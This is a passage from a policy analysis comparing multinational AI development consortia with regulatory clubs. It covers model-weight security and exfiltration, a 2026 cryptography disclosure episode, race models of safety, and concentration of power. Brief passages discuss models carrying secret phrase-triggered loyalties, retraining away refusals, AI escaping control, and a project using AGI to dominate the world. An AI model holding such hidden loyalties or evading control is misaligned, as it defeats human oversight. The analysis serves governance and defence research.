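A consortium changes these incentives somewhat. Each country that joins has less reason to attack, and an attack on a shared site harms all the owners, who may respond together. China is the country most capable of both sabotage and spying, so its membership would remove it as a saboteur but make its spying easier. Under the plan for multi-sovereign deterrence, members would have a lawful way to switch off the chips instead of sabotaging them, but this would help only member governments.

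### What each organisation has to protect

A joint-development consortium and a regulatory club hold different secrets.

| Information | In a consortium | In a regulatory club | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The consortium holds them for its members | They stay with the developer | A working copy of the model |
| Training methods | Researchers from many countries know them | They stay with the developer, apart from what a licence requires | A cheaper way to build a rival |
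| Results of safety tests | Members share them | Members share them | A guide to which models are worth stealing or misusing |
| Compute records | They cover the consortium's own sites | They cover every large site in the club | A list of targets for sabotage |

Older joint projects shared much more by default. Intelsat gave its members access to both its inventions and its technical data, according to Forethought. If an AI consortium did this with training methods, one careless member could leak work that all the members had funded.

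A club of countries can do most of its work while sharing much less information than a secret joint programme would require. When the Canadian regulator tests a model, the French regulator needs to know which tests the Canadians ran, how the model scored, and whether the developer changed it afterwards, but doesn't need the model's weights. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number without learning what the owner computed on it. Some test results are dangerous to share, such as a set of prompts that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but the regulator can report that such prompts exist without disclosing their text.

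The drawback is that the club has weaker evidence. If the French regulator suspects that Canada tested its national champion leniently, a table of scores won't reassure it. The regulator would have to send its own testers to the developer's site, and each visit gives more people access to the model, so a club whose members distrust one another may have some of a consortium's security problems.

### Securing the weights

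The five-level security scale that Brundage uses comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws and planting devices in the hardware. At level 4, the defender should withstand an attack by about 100 skilled people working for a year with $10 million and a leading state's tools. At level 5, the attackers might number 1,000, work for years and spend up to $1 billion.

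Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect disloyal insiders. They also recommend that developers limit how anyone can use the weights, for example by allowing queries but not copying, and hire outsiders to test the defences by attacking them. They recommend chips that keep the weights encrypted even during use, though this technology was immature when they wrote. Protection against the most capable states would need much more investment over several years.

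Another of their measures limits how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the site's outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second, copying the model takes more than 11 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They work best at a site that only does research. If a million people use the model at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the connection has to carry 200 megabytes a second, and a thief who hid the weights in a tenth of that traffic could copy them in 14 hours.

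A multinational consortium makes all of these measures harder to apply. Members will want data centres at home, and each centre that runs the model needs a copy of the weights. They will also want their own citizens on the technical staff, and their ministers, auditors and security services will ask for briefings. If each person with access to the weights has a one in 10,000 chance of giving them away in any year, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 2.5% with 50 such people, 22% with 500, and 78% with 3,000, which is the whole staff of the laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed. The rate at Los Alamos was higher than this, with at least four spies among several thousand staff in under three years.

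The number of members matters less for secrecy than how much access they demand. Thirty countries could fund a laboratory where only 50 people, all at one site, can access the weights. But 29 of those countries would then depend on the host state for all their information about the model, and a government that has paid a few hundred million euros may not accept that. A single company has a much milder version of this problem, because its shareholders don't ask to inspect the weights.

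### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Members might fight over discoveries like one made in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. But a government that learned to exploit them might eventually be able to read other governments' messages.

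OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their progress in cryptography research. VandeHei says the private talks took place in the summer and that Google, to a lesser extent, reported similar progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

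The public found out on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Their statement named no company, as Robinson reports in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (2026). The warning therefore came two to six months after the first talks.

Some allies were better informed than others. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not give the date when the centre learned of it, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. EU officials had to reassure the public without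 reliable information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), an Azerbaijani summary of a Politico article. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to keep receiving the most important information late. The EU had already waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in September (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

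If a joint project had made the discovery, its rules would have decided who heard.

| Design | Who would have learned the details | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | The committee's six members and their advisers | Both signatories, before either told a third country |
| MacAskill's draft treaty | Whichever founders the United States chose to tell | The United States, because disclosing research is not among the major decisions |
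| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Up to 33 full members, which have access to sensitive work | A board of national representatives |
| MAGIC | The facility's vetted staff | MAGIC's leadership, which must approve research before sharing it |

The events of December most resemble the first row, with Britain inside and the rest of Europe outside, although this happened through an old intelligence partnership and no AI consortium exists. Under MacAskill's proposal, the allies would have bought 15% of the project and still had no right to know about a weakness in their own communications. He could fix this by adding disclosure to the list of major decisions, but then four founders could block a warning to everyone else.

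The Centre's laboratory would have shared the secret with the most governments. If each of the 33 governments had briefed five people, 165 people would have known, in addition to the researchers. Limits on outgoing data can't contain this kind of secret, since an expert could explain the main idea in a conversation. Rumours alone do harm. According to Faisal, warnings about AI and encryption had already unsettled cryptocurrency markets by early December.

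The order in which members learn of a weakness would matter as much as which members are entitled to know. The host state's officials would probably hear first, from staff in the building. If they knew a month before the others, their spies could exploit the weakness while other members still relied on the old cryptography. Many governments, including the United States, have one agency that both breaks and protects codes, so the agency that ought to send the warning may have a reason to delay it. A consortium would need a rule that all entitled members be told at the same time, within days of the researchers confirming the result. The rule would be hard to enforce, because the other members might never find out about a delay.

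A regulatory club would have had an easier task. The developer would report the weakness to its own regulator, which would check it and tell every member to replace the affected systems by a set date. Members could do so without seeing the mathematics, because the replacement standards are already public. Only a few cryptographers from other countries would need to read the proof, on site, to confirm that the warning was justified. That would answer Preneel's complaint with little loss of secrecy. The club would still need the United States to agree to such a reporting duty, which it has not done.

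Secrecy may not have gained much time. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and Chinese developers are only months behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness within a year, warning all members early is more useful than keeping it secret for a few more months.

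The balance would be different for a weakness with no known remedy. Members' experts would need the details to design one, and the consortium's habit of working together would help. At the other extreme, some results can simply be published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

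EFAI's commitment to open science suits results like those of July, but a result like December's would need an exception. Its seven founders would have to agree in advance whether their own governments should learn of such a result before the other 20 EU members do.

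## Whether joint development makes AI safer

Advocates of joint development argue that it would make AI safer. Their argument depends on four premises: rival developers cut precautions to win, merging them removes the pressure to do so, the merged project spends the time it gains on safety, and the project adds no danger as large as the one it removes. The last two premises need as much support as the first two, because a consortium could end a race between companies and then use their combined chips to build dangerous models sooner.

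### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the first half of this argument mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

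Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so they rarely decide the race if µ is 10.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams face the same choice and pick the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it expects to gain d × s × e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting precautions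 when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Two teams choose complete safety at the same values. If enmity fell to 0.5, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

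| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every column of the table, risk is lower when there are fewer teams. Risk rises when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them too.

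Having fewer teams doesn't always reduce the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Both chances are small, though, so this exception matters little for dangerous races.

### The effect of a lead

When every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 1, three American companies have capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and the best Chinese company has 1.0. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the American companies merge and stay at 1.5, their nearest rival is 0.5 behind and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If pooling their chips and staff raises them to 1.8,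 the chance falls to 20%. If China then merges its own companies and reaches 1.4, the chance rises to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, which overstates the benefit of a merger between allies, because such a merger removes only the mildest rivalries. Suppose the American companies minded losing to one another only a fifth as much as losing to China. Before any merger, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5, which is its lead of 0.1 over the next American company divided by an enmity of 0.2. After the merger, its closest rival would be China's company, 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1, which would hold the leader to the same safety level. Merging would therefore not improve safety unless it also increased the lead.

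The zero in the table's last row comes from assuming that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slowly. As MAGIC's critics point out, nobody yet knows how to achieve that at any speed, so a sole developer in no hurry could still cause a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions for a race between two states. If the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but both benefit from them. Assuming that the loser's precautions matter fits AI better, since a company that comes second still has a powerful model.

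When they also let luck affect the result, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly settles the race. In the case they plot, this reverses when a state that drops all precautions is favored about 400 to 1 to win against an equally capable state that takes every precaution. A lead in frontier AI seems less decisive than that, since companies a few months behind still find customers, though AI that speeds up AI research could change this. For now, openness about capabilities probably does more good than the table suggests.

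### Do rivals cut precautions?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Pausing would lose the company revenue, so this could be an excuse. But in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. It seems unlikely that people who only wanted an excuse to continue would ask for a way to slow everyone, though critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

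*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people playing a game repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. However, they had much less to lose than people running companies or countries.

Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among companies further down the supply chain generally leads to more investment in safety. However, those companies are competing for customers rather than racing for one large prize.

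*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition could matter under pessimistic assumptions. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, dividing their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan sets up the model so that laboratories that race finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both numbers come from another group's scenario, so the differences between the rows below are more informative than the absolute values.

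| Arrangement | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| All follow one rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow one rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Each of the three racing laboratories considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the others bear the rest. Each also improves its chance of winning by arriving early, whereas under a common rule all three arrive together and none gains an advantage. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month's delay only if that month adds at least 33 times as much safety as the laboratories would require under the common rule.

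If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two profit-seeking companies may restrain themselves without a merger or rule. A disaster would end both companies' profits, so if the danger is great enough, each prefers to wait for safety research to catch up, and endless racing is no longer a stable outcome. At moderate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. At low levels, the companies race.

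### A consortium that merges nobody

The safety argument applies to consortia that absorb existing developers, as Brundage's would, or forbid them to train frontier models, as MAGIC would. A consortium of middle powers, such as EFAI, would add a developer without absorbing or restricting Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In the first column of the race table, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%.

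*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. The paper makes an exception for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful (UChicago Harris, 2026). Companies have less reason to hurry if the rival that might beat them is moving slowly and seems likely to keep its word.

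The public project probably has to be a serious contender for this to work. A promise to be careful from a laboratory with EFAI's budget gives OpenAI no reason to change its plans. A larger middle-power consortium might have some effect, but it would also have a political reason to hurry, because its members would be funding it to catch up.

### China outside the consortium

Most plans for a Western consortium leave China out, at least at first. Gan's table gives an idea of how much this could reduce the safety benefit. If the laboratories could delay by at most 12 months before an outsider overtook them, their common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is about two-fifths of the reduction they could achieve with no limit on delay. Chinese developers are less than 12 months behind the American leaders by most accounts, so an actual consortium might gain less.

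Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, considers merging Western development into one project closely tied to the US government. Merging would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and good regulation could have restrained separate companies anyway. Competition between companies can also improve safety, since they look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

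Joint development could ease or intensify the race with China. Combined compute should speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would let it slow down later, when its models became dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster than the United States could. The Western project might lose time to bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it hard to justify a six-month pause to voters. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably intensify the race, though they are very unsure.

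A longer lead doesn't always make the country behind more careful either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile follower waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile follower that is close behind will cut corners for a chance of winning. China is close behind the West, and relations are poor. A Western consortium that extended its lead from six months to nine might therefore only make China more desperate, while a lead of several years might persuade it to stop cutting corners.

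One response is to offer the trailing country something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because both sides prefer it to a race. But when the prize for winning is high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is of certain sizes. MacAskill would make a similar offer to countries that stop frontier training, but it would be worth more to Brazil, which isn't trying to lead, than to China.

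Centralising has a mixed effect on security too. One project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the government's best protection. But it is a more valuable target, so it may attract larger attacks before its defences are ready. If it grows large enough, it may also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would probably protect its models from criminals and weaker states better than several would, but might not protect them better from China, which would be more able and more determined to steal them. They also think the US government could secure several companies if it chose to. A multinational consortium would be less secure than the national project they consider, because more governments would want access.

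### Spending the lead

A merged project has more compute than any of the companies that formed it, so it could reach dangerous capabilities sooner. On Gan's assumptions, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. If three equal laboratories merged and still used half their compute for capability research, they would finish in about 12 and a half months instead of 18. They could also cut that share from half to a sixth, still finish in 18 months, and use the freed compute for safety.

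MacAskill would gladly accept the earlier AGI that his larger training runs would bring in exchange for developers who could stop and start at will. He thinks even a pause of a few months at the right time could be hugely valuable. But the pause would happen only if the project recognised the right time and its members agreed to stop.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a consortium could find it hard to stop, even if its original reason for building AI disappeared. The project's scientists feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany wasn't close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that winter for this reason, and hardly anyone followed him. The others tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, but by then the project also had its own momentum.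 An AI consortium's member governments would want a return on their money, and a pause would delay the medicines or military advantages expected from each new model.

A monopoly can be under pressure even without a competitor. NASA was not racing a rival when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but it had a crowded schedule to keep. Managers overruled engineers who warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

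Governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance how to use a lead. The founding treaty might reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, or set a minimum interval between model generations. Members could still waive these rules, but they would have to do so openly.

Critics also worry that a committee of governments would be slow or incompetent. Slowness is partly the aim, since the safety argument is for taking dangerous steps slowly, even if one takes five years. It is harmful when an outsider is close behind, or when a model misbehaves and somebody has to act within hours. Both problems are easier to manage if the project needs broad consent to continue but a single qualified person can stop it. Incompetence is harder to fix. MacAskill lists it among the disadvantages of an international project because poor decisions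 could lead to AI escaping human control. He proposes hiring an experienced company to do the technical work, which keeps the engineers' skill but leaves governments to make decisions about technology they may not understand.

### One project and one set of mistakes

If all the leading researchers work in one organisation, they may share a wrong idea about how to make AI safe, and nobody outside will have the knowledge or access to correct them. Suppose a project's own reviewers miss 30% of serious flaws. Adding an equally good outside team whose mistakes were independent of theirs would reduce the share of flaws missed to 9%. A team that had learned the same methods from the same people would help much less.

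The counterargument is that several projects also create several chances of disaster. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A joint project with a 20% chance would be four times as dangerous as any one of the five, but still slightly safer than all of them together. Variety is useful in medicine because one successful drug is enough, but with AI that could escape control, a single failure might cause a catastrophe.

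The real advantage of merging is smaller than this because developers aren't independent. They use similar methods, so if one company's model lacks a flaw, the others' may well lack it too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are also more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike.

A consortium could preserve some internal variety. Brundage proposes that the partner companies attack each other's models, and Hausenloy and colleagues are open to having several laboratories instead of one. These arrangements would catch some errors, but an internal critic's career depends on the project. A better arrangement would let outside researchers test the models and publish their findings, with pay from a fund that the consortium doesn't control.

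### Regulating the pace instead

A regulatory club preserves several approaches to AI development and the critics who come with them. It also leaves competition in place, and how much harm that does depends on whether the club regulates only precautions or also the speed of development.

In Gan's calculation, safety research normally takes 5% of each laboratory's compute. If a rule raised this to 25% for all three laboratories, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would respond by moving compute from customers to capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%, because the extra safety research makes any given speed less risky. Without this response, the probability of catastrophe would fall further.

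This is also the weakness of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan expects the audits to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race. That may be too optimistic, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary measures work in the long term.

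A club that limited speed could achieve most of the expected benefits of a merger. The 6% in Gan's table comes from a rule that binds three separate laboratories, which share no building or model. So the case for joint development, as far as it rests on ending the race, is a case for governments to control the pace of all the leading developers. A merger is one way to do that, and it may be easier to check because inspectors would have only one project to watch. A club would have to measure how much compute each company uses for capability research, which current verification methods can't do reliably. If China stayed outside, a club would also face the same limit on delay as a merger.

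Clubs could help even without a speed limit by making companies disclose what their unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a model, because one could build a large lead before its rival could respond. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that knowledge usually makes things worse, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, each can agree to go slowly because it would notice if the other sped up.

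A consortium might achieve something similar by publishing everything. Gan calculates that if every laboratory released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A publication rule like CERN's might therefore make a race less likely as well as spread knowledge. However, the findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, and anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model.

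### Joint safety research alone

Countries could collaborate only on safety research, without merging AI development or trying to change its pace, as in Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project. This would avoid most of the dangers of a merger. The project wouldn't train frontier models, so it wouldn't bring dangerous capabilities closer by pooling chips, and companies with different methods would continue to exist.

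Sharing the results with rivals makes sense in the race model, since a rival may win and everyone would then depend on its precautions. Suppose the winner raises its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. This is worth 0.1 to the losing team if enmity is 0.5, but nothing if enmity is 1, because the loser then considers the winner's success as bad as a disaster. Governments that would rather risk a catastrophe than lose to China have no reason to help China avoid one. However, few governments are likely to feel that way about every kind of AI.

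Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success did much to start the current AI race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists advancing AI capabilities as one of four risks when rivals cooperate on safety research. The others are that the work could help one rival more than another, reveal secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

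These risks vary a good deal from one kind of research to another:

| Research | Could it raise capability? | What might partners reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices for verifying agreements | Hardly at all | Details of chips and data centres |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | A little, if developers train models to do well on them | Which models are most dangerous |
| Monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour | Somewhat, because companies could give agents harder jobs | Weak points in their defences |
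| Studying a model's inner workings | Somewhat, because it may suggest better designs | Model weights, unless they use public ones |
| Training models to follow instructions | Considerably, because obedient models are more useful | Valuable training methods |

Verification devices and tests carry little risk, which is another reason for rivals to start with them, while close allies could take on riskier research. But the research that does most to make models safe may be among the riskiest, so a project that avoided every capability risk would also avoid some of the most important problems.

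Better safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. In Gan's calculation, if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if development continued at the same speed. But racing laboratories would put more compute into capability research, so the risk would fall only to 66%, losing about a quarter of the gain. The remaining benefit is still worthwhile, and a government can obtain it for much less than a frontier laboratory costs.

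Rivals may find it easier to begin joint safety research soon than to begin it later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. EFAI could begin without either country, since its modest computing time is enough to study published models in detail and try out new safety methods.

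## Legitimacy and the concentration of power

Even if a consortium made AI safer, people outside it could ask what right it had to decide for them. Its models could change their jobs, armies and politics, and some consortium designs would forbid them to build models of their own. The consortium's power would be dangerous if one leader or government gained control of it.

### Three senses of legitimacy

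People who call a project legitimate may mean that the states it binds have agreed to it, that it makes decisions fairly, or that it benefits the people it affects. A project can have one of these without the others. A dictator can sign a treaty for 50 million people who have never voted, which gives the project the state's consent but does not make it fair or beneficial. Scientists who secretly developed a cheap malaria vaccine would benefit many people without anyone having authorised their work.

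| Form | Consent of the states bound | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open laboratory like CERN | Easy, because it restricts nobody outside | Strong: one vote per state, published results | Available to all, though countries with chips and skills gain most |
| Middle-power laboratory | Easy, for the same reason | Good for members | Mostly for members |
| Commercial consortium like Intelsat | Founders agree freely; others comply or lose trade | Votes follow equity | Profits and promises for outsiders |
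| Training monopoly | Needs almost every state | Depends on who runs it | Potentially the widest, if members share |
| Secret programme | Partners at most | Almost none, since parliaments may not know | Its only claim, and outsiders can't check it |

Consent gives a treaty less legitimacy when countries would be heavily penalized for refusing. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, Brazil could refuse to give up frontier training, but it would then lose all AI-related trade, so its agreement would mainly show that it needed the trade.

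### No single government in control

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill argues that an international project would be more legitimate than an American government one and less likely to end in dictatorship, because its members would restrain one another. He thinks regulated private development would spread power more widely, but would probably be less secure and involve more racing. He considers a UN-led project more legitimate still, but it would be harder to set up, could stall in the Security Council, and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

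The argument for a consortium is strongest when the alternative is a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government might be able to centralise AGI development under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and control how scarce supplies are distributed. Centralisation could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else in the country. If so, a president wouldn't need a new law and would face only the usual checks from courts, Congress and elections. In a consortium, allies with voting rights would be an additional check.

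How much other member countries would check the power of the United States depends on what they vote on. MacAskill's proposal would let the United States decide ordinary matters alone, giving it control of most of the research, but no single government would control deployment.

Joint control can also weaken accountability. A national project answers to one legislature and one electorate. When nine governments decide in private, each can tell its own parliament that the others insisted. Voters in New Zealand who disliked the result could replace their government, but this would change only one founder's position. Publishing each government's votes would help.

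### A world government in practice

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world without anyone planning it. By default, the project's governing board would decide what the AI obeys. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing the models, but nobody could force it to.

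For this to happen, AI progress would have to be very fast, last a long time and depend little on anyone outside the project. Forethought takes the possibility seriously but doesn't claim to know that these conditions will hold. If rivals stay six months behind, they may have powerful AI of their own before the leader has had time to build many factories or weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given conflicting reports on how much AI speeds up research, so the question remains open.

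A dictatorship in one country would require much less. A leader who wants to overthrow a democracy today needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, the leader would need only the few people who controlled the systems, and the systems wouldn't have to be better than other countries'.

Adding members to a project makes it harder for one leader to take over, because the others can object, but it also leaves fewer outside powers to resist the project. Forethought accepts that a consortium would have more military and economic strength than one country, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would have fewer potential adversaries. Outsiders would therefore be less able to force it to share its models. Because a captured consortium is more dangerous than a captured national project, its internal safeguards are very important.

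### Safeguards inside a consortium

A supermajority rule prevents the largest member from making a decision alone. The members could reserve supermajorities for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, and use a simple majority for the rest, such as starting a trial that the board could end the following week. But a series of small decisions can add up to an irreversible change. For example, a board could extend a trial month by month until hospitals and power grids depended on the model.

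Votes can also be bought or forced. In 1990 Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorising the Gulf War, and the United States soon cut off aid to Yemen. All eight of the other founders in MacAskill's plan rely on American intelligence or military protection, so a US president who needed five of their votes could use that dependence to win them. A secret ballot would protect small members from such pressure, but it would also hide their votes from their own parliaments.

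MacAskill's plan to split the key to the weights among the founders protects a stored model but not a running one. It also allows any four founders to refuse to unlock the weights until they get something in return. Sastry and colleagues list a related idea, multiparty control of training runs, which would require several parties to approve a risky run and so would work before a dangerous model existed. MacAskill's kill switches are meant to stop the host state from using a data centre it has seized. But if any founder could use them alone, one angry government or anyone with a stolen code could cut off everybody's service.

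Another safeguard is to limit what the models will do. MacAskill's draft calls for rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide today, because if a model refused to help with a coup, every copy of it would refuse. However, whoever controls the training could give the model a secret loyalty triggered only by a particular phrase, and testers might never find it. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

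Belfield considers letting licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country hold the weights, with monitoring to prevent copying and some kinds of dangerous retraining. This would make it harder for a host state to withhold the model from its partners, but it would also give more people a chance to remove the model's limits.

Courts could protect a small member from a majority that breaks the rules. MacAskill's draft has no court, so members would vote on whether to enforce the treaty, including when they are accused of breaking it themselves. CERN's Convention sends unresolved disputes between members to the International Court of Justice. But a powerful state may ignore a ruling. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution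 calling on it to comply. EFAI's members would be in a better position, since they already accept the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

Individuals might have no access to a court. Chatham House sees CERN's legal privileges and immunities as protection against political pressure, but such immunities can also stop injured people from suing. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN was immune. An AI consortium could waive its immunity for harm caused by its models.

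An expiry date prevents the founders from fixing the rules permanently before anyone understands AGI. Forethought expects people to design better arrangements later, with AI's help. But members may give up the deadline before it does any good. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and states without nuclear weapons could have used its renewal to demand disarmament. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely in return for promises, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. An AI treaty could instead set an automatic penalty for delay, such as cutting the largest member's share of the votes to 40% on a fixed date, which would give that member a reason to negotiate.

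### Who should belong

| Members | Share of world population | Speed | Would outsiders obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders in MacAskill's plan | About 9% | Fairly fast, since most are already allies | Many might, but China has little reason to |
| The United States and China | About 21% | Slow to start, because neither trusts the other | Probably, since few others could resist both |
| All countries | Up to 100% | Slowest | Most likely, because they would have helped write the rules |

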